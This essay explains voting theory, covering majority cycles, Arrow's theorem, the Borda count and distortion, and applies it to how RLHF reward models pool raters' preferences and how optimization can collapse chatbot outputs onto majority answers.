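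Ortlieb and Carbon suggest why kitsch nevertheless continues to sell. In their model, people who feel a need for security and closeness are drawn to safe, familiar art, while those who want stimulation or independence prefer art that challenges them. The same person could want a Kinkade painting after a hard day at work and find it tedious on holiday. If so, a person's ratings of kitsch should change with their circumstances, and a single poll would not capture that change.

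Typical things can still be popular. People smile slightly at a typical pattern of dots and rank a typical performance highly, and Kinkade's prints sold in large numbers. A maker who aims for the typical usually produces something that many people like mildly, which does very well when the measure is how many people like it.

Suppose twenty listeners hear twenty distinctive songs and one typical song. Each listener gives a different distinctive song 10 out of 10 and the other nineteen 4, and everyone gives the typical song 6. The distinctive songs average 4.3, so the typical song has the highest average. It would also beat any distinctive song 19 to 1 in a head-to-head vote. Yet every listener would rather hear one of the distinctive songs, and each would choose a different one.

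## Ranking whole options: what voting theory allows

The typical song is a Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the other twenty songs in a head-to-head majority vote. The listeners compare complete songs, so the result can't be a jumble of popular parts. But combining their rankings into one decision has its own problems.

### Majority votes and cycles

With only two options, majority voting is hard to improve on. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) explains Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that simple majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never counts a vote for an option against it, and lets a single changed vote break any tie.

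With three options, majorities can contradict one another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rank three pictures for their office.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lake | Forest | Street |
| Ben | Forest | Street | Lake |
| Cleo | Street | Lake | Forest |

Ana and Cleo prefer the lake to the forest, Ana and Ben prefer the forest to the street, and Ben and Cleo prefer the street to the lake. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described such cycles in 1785. Whichever picture the three hang, two of them would prefer the same alternative. If they vote between two pictures and then between the winner and the third, the order of the votes decides the result. The street wins if they start with the lake against the forest, and the lake wins if they start with the forest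 against the street.

None of these pictures is a terrible choice, since each is somebody's favourite. A longer cycle can lead to a worse result. The three playground donors each gain three points from their own item and lose one for each other item built. Suppose they start with a plan to build everything, then vote on dropping the climbing wall, then the pond, then the swings. Each cut passes by two votes to one. They end up with nothing, although all three would rather have everything. Each vote was between two complete playgrounds, so comparing whole options isn't enough to prevent a result that everyone regrets. Miller gives a similar cycle of four options in which one option is worse than another for every voter.

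### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. He considered procedures that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that such a procedure might reasonably meet:

- Unrestricted domain. The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
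- Social ordering. The result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto, or unanimity. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group's ranking puts it higher.
- Nondictatorship. There is no person whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference, whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on what anyone thinks of a third.

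Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no procedure meets all five conditions.

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) proves that any procedure meeting the other four conditions has a dictator. Suppose everyone ranks the street picture either first or last. The group must then rank it first or last too, even if opinion is evenly split. Otherwise, the group would rank some picture, say the lake, at least as high as the street, and the street at least as high as another, say the forest. Now let everyone move the forest above the lake. Nobody's comparison of the street with either picture changes, because the street is at one end of every ranking. By independence, the group must still rank the lake at least as high as the street and the street at least as high as the forest, and therefore the lake at least as high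 as the forest. But everyone now prefers the forest to the lake, so by unanimity the group must rank the forest above the lake, which is a contradiction.

Next, suppose everyone ranks the street last, and then one person at a time moves it to first place in their own ranking. The group ranks it last at the start and first at the end, and can never rank it in between. So there must be one person, whom we can call Dora, whose change moves the street from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top.

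Finally, let Dora rank the lake first, the street second and the forest third, while the others rank the lake and the forest however they like and leave the street where it is. Everyone compares the lake with the street as they did just before Dora's change, when the group ranked the street last, so the group prefers the lake to the street. Everyone compares the street with the forest as they did just after her change, when the group ranked the street first, so the group prefers the street to the forest. The group must then prefer the lake to the forest, even if only Dora does. A similar argument shows that she has the same power over pairs that include the street.

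A group that wants a ranking in every case must give up another condition. Majority comparison meets every condition except social ordering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists follow the political scientist William Riker in concluding that government by "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea, while others reply that nobody should demand all five conditions. Riker's conclusion concerns only whether a group has a single ranking. If a country's preferences among paintings form a cycle, its "most wanted painting" may not exist, however carefully the pollsters work.

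### Unanimity

A voting rule that satisfies unanimity never picks an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, because it must rank that alternative higher. Unanimity is one of the five conditions in Arrow's theorem, and many rules satisfy it by violating another. The theorem therefore does not prove that groups will end up with things nobody wants.

Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, examined 17 rules and found that only three can elect an option even when every voter prefers the same alternative. These are the donors' method of successive elimination, in which the winner of each vote faces the next option; Schwartz's method, which can accept any member of a cycle; and approval voting. Felsenthal thinks this fault should disqualify a rule, however rarely it occurs.

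Feature-by-feature voting has the same fault, and changing the majority needed on each feature doesn't fix it. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, proved that no method that treats voters alike and decides proposals separately can rule out a result that every voter likes less than another possible one, even when everyone's preferences are separable. The only exception is majority voting on exactly two proposals by an odd number of voters, where the result is always someone's first choice. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, reached a similar conclusion about assemblies that voters elect one seat at a time.

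Even a rule that respects unanimity guarantees only that an option will lose if everyone prefers another option on the ballot. If everyone would rather have a bare wall than any of the pictures, the rule can rule out the pictures only if a bare wall is also on the ballot.

### The Borda count

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed his voting rule to the French Royal Academy of Sciences in 1770. Each person ranks the options, and an option gets a point for every option ranked below it. With three options, first place earns two points, second earns one and last earns none. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to five people choosing a colour.

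| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Three people rank blue, red, green | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **6** | **2** |

Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best, so blue would beat either of the other colours in a head-to-head vote. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think this result poorly reflects what the group wants, and Felsenthal lists rejecting a majority's first choice among the faults that should disqualify a voting rule. This matters for chatbots because, under standard conditions, the usual way of training a reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts.

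In red's favor, nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. If the five have to share a painted room, red may be the more considerate choice. Majority rule lets three people have what they want however much the other two dislike it.

If the only options are red and blue, blue wins by three votes to two. Adding green changes the winner without changing anyone's preference between red and blue, which violates independence. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that independence is too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. He proposes a weaker condition, also explained in the textbook chapter *Aggregation*, that lets the group's choice between red and blue depend on how many options each person ranks between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with several other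 widely accepted ones.

The number of options a voter ranks between two others is a rough guide to how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. The two red supporters rank green between red and blue, which may mean that they strongly prefer red to blue, or only that green was on the list. If the organizer splits green into a light and a dark shade, and everyone ranks both shades where green was, red's lead grows to 12 points against 9, even though nobody feels any differently about red or blue. The Borda count is therefore more convincing when the options are a fair sample of the possibilities than when someone with an interest in the result draws up the list.

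The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If two of the blue supporters falsely rank red last, blue wins with 6 points to red's 5. When critics raised this, Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was intended for honest people. People who rate pictures for a survey have little reason to lie, so the problem matters less for a pollster than for a committee.

Both the Borda count and head-to-head voting are safer than plurality, which counts only first choices. In one of Felsenthal's examples, three of seven voters rank *a* first. The other four rank it last, but two of them put *b* first and two put *c* first, so *a* wins under plurality. The Borda count never elects an option that loses to every other head to head, as *a* does here. In Comitta's poll, thrillers won by plurality, so the result doesn't show how people who chose another genre felt about thrillers.

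### Strength of preference

Whether red should win depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another, which their rankings don't show. Suppose everyone scores their first choice 10 out of 10 and their last choice 0. If the blue supporters give red 9, red beats blue 47 to 30. If they give red 1, blue wins 30 to 23.

Distortion, which Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006, measures how badly a rule can go wrong for lack of this information. It is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to the winner's total utility, across all sets of utilities that fit the rankings.

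In a simple case from *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), half of 100 people prefer *a* to *b* and half prefer *b* to *a*, so a rule that uses only rankings might pick either. Suppose it picks *a*. The people who prefer *a* may hardly care, with a utility of about ½ for each option, while the others have a utility of 1 for *b* and 0 for *a*. Total utility is then about 25 for *a* and 75 for *b*, a ratio of 3.

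The same calculation gives some support to blue in the colour example. Researchers usually assume that each person's utilities add up to 1, so that nobody counts for more by using larger numbers. Choosing red is worst if the red supporters don't care which colour wins and the blue supporters want only blue. Blue is then 5.5 times as good as red. The worst case for choosing blue is the reverse, where red is 3 times as good as blue. A cautious organizer who knew only the rankings would therefore choose blue.

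The possible loss grows quickly with the number of options. If there are *m* options, the plurality winner is the first choice of at least 1/*m* of the people, each of whom has a utility of at least 1/*m* for it. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/*m*², while no option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most *m*², or 100 for ten options. According to Anshelevich and colleagues, no rule that picks a single winner from rankings can avoid growth of this order. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) notes that a suitable lottery over the options would reduce the growth to the order of √*m*.

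In this model, the ratio has no upper limit under the Borda count. If each of the twenty listeners gets utility only from their own favourite song, the typical song still wins, with a total utility of zero. But the ratio overstates the loss, since any other choice would have pleased only one listener in twenty.

Such cases are a poor reason to prefer plurality to the Borda count. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) shows that the Borda count does better under a more realistic model. In this model, people sometimes rank two options the wrong way round, and do so more often when they care less about the difference. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person ranks the better of two options higher 99% of the time when their utilities differ by 1, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1. In a large group, the size of a majority then partly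 reflects how strongly people feel. At this level of noise, the distortion of the Borda count is at most about 5, however many options there are, while the distortion of plurality can reach about 49 with 100 options.

This result depends on people giving inconsistent answers when their preferences are weak. Someone who slightly but steadily prefers lakes to forests will give the same answer every time, just like someone who can't stand forests.

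Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, so his procedures use only rankings. Amartya Sen later showed that giving each person a utility scale doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless the scales can be compared between people.

### Single-peaked preferences

Cycles can't occur if people's preferences are single-peaked. This means the options can be put in one order for everyone, so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that with an odd number of such voters, majority comparison always gives a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top.

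When people are lined up by their favourites, the middle person's favourite wins a vote against any option to its left. The middle person and everyone to their right prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to options on its right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the three bears, who share one pot of porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold, and Baby wants it warm, so warm wins. But suppose Mama's second choice is hot and Baby's is cold. Then hot beats warm, warm beats cold, and cold beats hot, so one bear who prefers either extreme to the middle is enough to cause a cycle.

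People's preferences may well be single-peaked when options vary along a single scale, such as temperature or length, but finished paintings differ in too many ways to fit on one scale. Discussion may help, since the Encyclopedia cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people closer to single-peaked preferences. Even then, the median can disappoint nearly everyone. The medium-sweet tea won every vote, although all but one of the voters might refuse to drink it.

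Distances can limit the loss even when options don't lie on a line. Suppose that people and options have positions in a space with any number of dimensions, and that a person's dissatisfaction is their distance from the winner. Anshelevich and colleagues describe a rule that uses only rankings and keeps total dissatisfaction to at most three times the smallest possible amount. This guarantee relies on dissatisfaction growing in proportion to distance.

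### Approval and grades

In approval voting, people tick every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most ticks wins. The count shows how many people would accept the winner, which a ranking does not. If only 5% of people tick the winning picture, it is probably not worth hanging.

The method assumes that people have a definite idea of what is acceptable, and it does not record their preferences among the options they tick. In another of Felsenthal's examples, three voters all prefer *a* to *b* and tick both. The two options tie for first, and a random tie-break could elect *b*. If nobody ticks an option without also ticking everything they like better, an option that everyone ranks below another can win only through such a tie. A final vote between the tied options would solve the problem.

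Grades record more than rankings do. Each person might grade every picture excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the picture with the highest median grade wins. With an odd number of people, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. The comparison between two pictures depends only on the grades people gave those two, so adding a third doesn't change it. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem didn't cover this way of voting.

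Choosing the option with the highest median grade can still go against a majority. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo give a harbour picture 6, 6 and 0 out of 10, and a map 10, 5 and 5. The harbour picture wins because its median is 6 and the map's is 5, although Ana and Cleo both prefer the map. Choosing the highest average would select the map here, but it assumes a point is worth the same to everyone.

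Using the median avoids that assumption, but people still need to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ widely, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies again. People also need to grade each picture on its own merits, because if Cleo marks the harbour down for hanging beside a better picture, the harbour's grade depends on which other pictures are shown.

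## Fitting one reward model to many people's ratings

In an election, every voter can rank all the candidates because the list is short and fixed. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that a chatbot's possible answers are unlimited and that each rater sees only a few of them. To score answers that nobody has rated, developers train a reward model on the raters' choices. Training a chatbot to raise these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

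### Comparisons and scores

A rater reads a prompt (a user's question or request) and compares two or more answers to it, usually written by an earlier version of the chatbot. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI paper in which raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Usually only one rater judges each pair, because a second opinion would double the cost.

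The main fault of the art polls does not directly apply to reward models, because raters judge whole answers. A rater who likes both historical figures and wild animals can still reject an answer that puts Washington beside a hippopotamus.

Most developers turn the choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater chooses a over b is

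1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means an even split, 1.1 means 75% choose a, and 2.2 means 90% do.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so confident mistakes add the most loss. Suppose 75 out of 100 raters choose a over b. With a gap of 0, the average loss is 0.69. With a gap of 3, the model predicts that 95% will choose a, and the 25 raters who chose b raise the average to 0.80. The average is lowest, at 0.56, when the gap is 1.1 and the model predicts the actual 75%.

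With three answers, an exact fit may not exist. Suppose 75% of raters choose a over b and 75% choose b over c. Each of these corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1, so the gap between a and c should be 2.2, and the formula predicts that 90% will choose a over c. If only 60% do, and raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit has two gaps of about 0.49. The model then predicts 62%, 62% and 73% instead of 75%, 75% and 60%, but it still matches each answer's total number of wins. In 100 comparisons with b and 100 with c, for example, a wins 75 + 60 = 135 times, and the model predicts 62 + 73 = 135.

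The formula assumes that each answer has one position on a scale shared by all raters, and that raters' choices vary randomly around that position. If 75% of choices favor answer a over answer b, every rater may slightly prefer answer a and pick answer b a quarter of the time, or three quarters of the raters may firmly prefer answer a and the rest firmly prefer answer b. The fitted scores are the same in both cases.

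### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant benefits the poorest 20% of students by ten points and harms everyone else by one point. The average student gains 1.2 points, but 80% of the ratings go against the mention, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

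Their main theorem is that a reward model fitted to such disagreement ranks answers by their Borda counts, meaning the average share of comparisons that each answer wins against the others. The proof uses the totals from the example with three answers. When the loss is at its lowest, a tiny change in one answer's score doesn't affect it, and this happens only when the model predicts the right total number of wins for that answer. If a has a higher score than b, the model predicts that a will do better than b against every other answer and win more than half of the comparisons between the two. It therefore predicts more total wins for a, and since its totals are right, a did win more.

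The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the model can give any answer any score. A small penalty on large scores, which developers often add, doesn't change the result.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the model's ranking of answers matches their ranking by average utility. The differences between individual people's utilities and the average must have the same distribution for every answer and be independent across answers. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because people's opinions of the grant vary far more than their opinions of ordinary advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

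### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

Suppose 100 raters compare four answers. Half rank the answers A, C, D, B, and the other half rank them B, C, D, A.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 raters rank A, C, D, B | 150 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 raters rank B, C, D, A | 0 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| **Borda total** | **150** | **150** | **200** | **100** |

C gets the highest fitted score, although no one ranks it first. It ties with A and with B head to head, so its whole advantage comes from comparisons with D, which all 100 raters rank below it. C's score is about 0.53 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 63% of raters will choose C over A, but only 50% do.

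Without D, the other three answers tie at 100 points each. If the developers instead replace D with a slightly worse version of A, which everyone ranks just below A, then A wins with 200 points and B and C get 150 each, even though every rater still ranks A, B and C in the same order as before.

The chatbot usually writes the answers that raters compare, so the kinds of answers it tends to write can affect the scores. If it writes many clumsy versions of one kind of answer, a good version of that kind will easily win many comparisons.

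As with the medium-sweet tea, whether C is a bad choice depends on how much people mind a compromise, which their rankings don't show.

### Unanimity and majorities

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested reward models against two requirements that theorists use to judge voting rules. The first is unanimity, and the second is pairwise majority consistency, which requires the fitted scores to give the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if the model can produce one. They proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting with the Bradley-Terry loss or a wide range of other losses can fail both requirements.

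Their counterexample is easier to follow if we call the model's only two features detail and warmth. Answers a, b and c have 2, 1 and 0 units of detail and 1, 1 and 0 units of warmth. Three quarters of raters like both qualities, but care three times as much about warmth. The rest dislike detail and are indifferent to warmth. Each answer also has a variant with 0.1 units less detail, and the variant of c is 0.05 units warmer as well. Every rater prefers the variant of c to c itself, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. But the best-fitting weights are about 0.71 for detail and 0.08 for warmth, so the model scores the variant below c. Detail alone can explain most of the choices between the other answers, and the model has no other weight it could adjust to fit this pair.

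So a form of the art polls' problem can return even though the raters judged whole answers, because the model has to express their judgments through features. If the model can give any answer any score, the fitted model ranks answers by Borda count, which preserves any preference that all raters share but can go against the majority's. Real reward models lie between these two cases. Ge and colleagues note that a neural network can extract features and then add them up with weights, as their proof requires. But training can also change the features, which gives a real model more freedom than the one in the proof.

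Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it fails such basic requirements. They point to the custom of having only one rater judge each pair, so that one answer gets the only recorded vote. They prove that a reward model fitted to such records gives the top score to any answer that beats all the others in them.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the one rater who judges a pair may disagree with most people. Suppose a different random rater judges each of the six pairs formed by A, B, C and D. C has a one in four chance of beating all the others, and A and B each have a one in eight chance. Half the time, no answer beats all the others.

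Xiao and colleagues suggest training only on the majority's choice when several raters judge each pair. If every rater ranks every answer and the scores are unrestricted, this method respects unanimity and finds the Condorcet winner if there is one. However, it gives a 51-to-49 majority the same weight as a 100-to-0 majority.

No set of scores can agree with every majority if the majorities form a cycle, as they did with the lake, forest and street pictures. Fitting gives those three pictures equal scores and predicts an even split for each pair, although the raters split two to one each time. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles are the only obstacle apart from ties. They estimate that about 6% of all possible mixtures of rankings of three answers produce a cycle. With three or more raters,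 the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

They assume that each rater independently draws a random ranking. Answers can differ in quality, but only within fixed limits, so a long list must contain many that are nearly equal. Raters who can all recognize a correct answer would produce fewer cycles. A cycle among mediocre answers also does little harm if a better answer beats them all, but under the same assumptions such a winner becomes rare too. With three raters, the probability that one exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers.

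### How much satisfaction pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how well RLHF serves people on average, rather than considering majorities. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and makes choices according to their own Bradley-Terry formula. The parameter β sets how consistent these choices are, and β = 5 gives the same level of noise as the earlier example of Alipour and Goyal's model.

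They measure the worst-case loss by distortion. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5.

A case like the Pell Grant shows why. Suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The other 80% get 0.1 from every ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, against 0.08 for each ordinary answer. But at β = 5, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, and the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. With a small adjustment to the numbers, the split is exactly even and the data contain no sign of which answer is special. A method is then unlikely to pick it from a long list.

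Gölz and colleagues prove that when RLHF training can change the chatbot by any amount, distortion is always above this minimum and at most the square of that minimum, which is 6.4 at β = 5. Alipour and Goyal's later bound for the Borda count lowers this upper limit to about 5.

Developers usually keep the chatbot fairly close to its original version, and under that constraint the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. The reason is similar to how D affects the contest between A, B and C. Suppose raters mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, that the chatbot can hardly ever give. The scores of a and b then depend on how each does against c, although the chatbot is choosing between a and b. A tiny minority who love b can put it ahead of a, even if a is much better on average. If some pairs of answers also come up together unusually often, distortion can be unlimited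 even at a fixed β.

The exponential result assumes that raters compare answers from a very different mixture than the one the chatbot normally gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether distortion can be that large when the two mixtures match. They also show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the minimum distortion. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons.

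Losses on real preferences may be much smaller than these worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. When Nash learning chose one mixture of coffees for everyone, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28, meaning that group got roughly a fifth less satisfaction than its own best fixed mixture would have given it. The experiment didn't test RLHF, and people may disagree more about answers to a contested question than about coffee.

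### Reward models on contested prompts

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public set of comparisons in which some raters were told to pick the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then gave reward models pairs of answers to prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these prompts, and one trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so for 4%. A model trained on both sets, without data on which instructions each rater had followed, scored the harmful answer higher for 25%, a compromise that neither set of instructions asked for.

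Raters also disagree when they have the same instructions. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Not counting ties and disputes with only slight preferences, raters favoured different answers for 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that the most common source of disagreement was the length of the answers, which played a part in about four cases in ten.

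Zhang and colleagues then tested reward models from 2024 on pairs of answers that the models had not seen. One model had been trained on the raters' combined scores to predict helpfulness from 1 to 5. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one and 0.86 points apart when most raters called a tie. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34 points, so the model scored strong disagreement much like agreement. They report a similar pattern for Bradley-Terry models, even those trained on every individual rating.

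A reward model that fit the ratings exactly would give similar scores to two answers that split raters evenly. But reward models usually score answers to new prompts, using patterns learned from other prompts. If most raters preferred longer answers on those prompts, the model may score the longer answer much higher even when raters of the new prompt would be evenly split.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing a single winner also hides agreement. They asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two people accepted more than one answer.

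That percentage is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some rejected answers made sense from a particular local point of view. The researchers did not train a reward model. Also, people who find two answers acceptable may still all prefer the same one.

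### Noise and shared standards

Defenders of pooling can reply that much of this disagreement is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use their memory of a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better.

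If each person has a fixed preference but gives the opposite answer 20% of the time, someone who rates the same pair twice will give the same answer 68% of the time. Two people with identical tastes will also agree 68% of the time, so raters can disagree on about a third of pairs without any difference in taste. The sample is small, but the result weakens the argument from the causes that Zhang and colleagues identified. A rater who chose the longer answer one day might choose the shorter one a few days later. To separate lasting taste from noise, researchers need repeated ratings like those Hönekopp collected for faces.

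Random noise in the ratings does little damage if there is enough data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chatbots meant to be engaging, describes reward models trained on one randomly chosen opinion for each pair of answers. These models still predicted the choice well on pairs where three raters agreed. This supports pooling ratings where people agree, but it isn't evidence about pairs where they disagree.

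Totals over many prompts can also hide disagreement about particular ones. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared paid crowdworkers with experts on 2,885 pairs of chatbot answers from the MultiPref dataset, using only pairs where each group was unanimous. The two groups chose opposite winners for 9.2% of the pairs, yet ranked the dataset's six chatbots identically. Jha estimates that with twenty chatbots the two rankings would almost certainly have differed somewhere. Many reversals on single prompts can leave a chatbot's overall rank unchanged, but they still matter for a reward model, which has to score the answers to each prompt.

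Some noise also leans in one direction, and more data does not remove it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give a rating without having a settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent ratings had therefore not cancelled out. This doesn't prove that the new verdicts were better, since the inconsistent raters may also have shared some real opinions.

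Ghafouri and colleagues accept that pooling works when raters understand the question the same way, have stable views, and can express them through the rating task. Ratings of factual accuracy often come close to meeting these conditions. If each rater independently recognizes the correct answer 80% of the time, the majority vote of three raters is right about 90% of the time, and that of eleven about 99%.

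Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a difference of this kind in a widely used reward model. They asked three people to estimate how many out of ten users would prefer each answer in a pair. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and at 0.57 for prompts with several good answers. The test covered only 150 pairs and relied on three people's guesses about what other users would prefer.

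Even on factual questions, pooling removes only the errors that raters make independently. If a fluent but false answer convinces 60% of raters, it beats the correct answer in 65% of votes among three people and 75% among eleven.

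## Optimizing a model's output against the pooled score

If a fluent but false answer convinces 60% of raters, a reward model fitted to their choices scores it only slightly above the correct one. Training the chatbot to maximize that score can still lead it to give the false answer almost every time. The same can happen with matters of taste, where neither answer is wrong but 40% of people rarely see the one they prefer.

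### How a small majority becomes a near-certainty

A chatbot assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and picks one at random according to those probabilities. RLHF adjusts the probabilities to maximize

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model.

The starting model is the chatbot as it stood before this stage. The divergence is the average, over the answers the new chatbot gives, of the natural logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its starting probability. Developers include this penalty because a reward model is unreliable for answers unlike those that raters have seen. The number β sets the size of the penalty. (Gölz and colleagues used the same letter for something else, the consistency of raters' choices.)

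When the probabilities are as good as they can be, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This is true only if the reward, minus β times the logarithm of the new probability over the starting one, comes to the same number for every answer. Rearranging gives the solution:

new probability is proportional to starting probability × e^(reward/β).

With two answers, the new odds are the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. A 60/40 split among raters gives a gap of 0.405, the natural logarithm of 60/40. The table shows how often the chatbot gives the more popular answer if both answers were equally likely at the start.

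| | Raters split 51/49 | Raters split 60/40 | Raters split 75/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 51% | 60% | 75% |
| β = 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 90% |
| β = 0.1 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| β = 0.01 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1 the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.1 it gives the more popular answer 98% of the time, although no rater feels any more strongly about it. With no penalty, the chatbot gives only the majority's answer, even if the majority is 51 to 49, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

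A longer list of answers doesn't prevent this. Suppose ten answers start with equal probability, and raters prefer one of them to each of the others by 60 to 40 but are evenly split between any two of the rest. The chatbot gives the favourite 14% of the time at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.1.

For a single answer, such concentration satisfies more people. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, a chatbot that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. One that gives A 60% of the time, without knowing who is asking, satisfies only 52%. But always giving A means that the same 40% never get the answer they prefer, and that everyone who asks for a story, a slogan or a joke gets much the same one.

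### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" to mean the extreme case in which a chatbot virtually ignores a minority's preference. A small β can produce something close to this, but they attribute preference collapse to a lopsided starting model.

Suppose raters prefer B to A by 60 to 40, but the starting model gives A 99 times as often as B. At β = 1, the odds of A become 99 × 40/60, or 66 to 1, so the chatbot gives A more than 98% of the time even though most raters prefer B. At β = 0.1, A's share falls to 63%. A large β keeps the chatbot close to the starting model, and a small one exaggerates the raters' preferences. If the starting model never gives an answer, no reward can make the chatbot give it.

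Xiao and colleagues measured how strongly real models favour one answer over another, using pairs of answers generated by two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models' odds between the two answers were usually extreme, while the reward models' preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible. A model's probability for an answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so any particular long answer is very improbable. The extreme odds are therefore weaker evidence that minority opinions disappear. A chatbot may favour one short wording over one long wording by a million to one and still express both ideas often, because there are far more long wordings.

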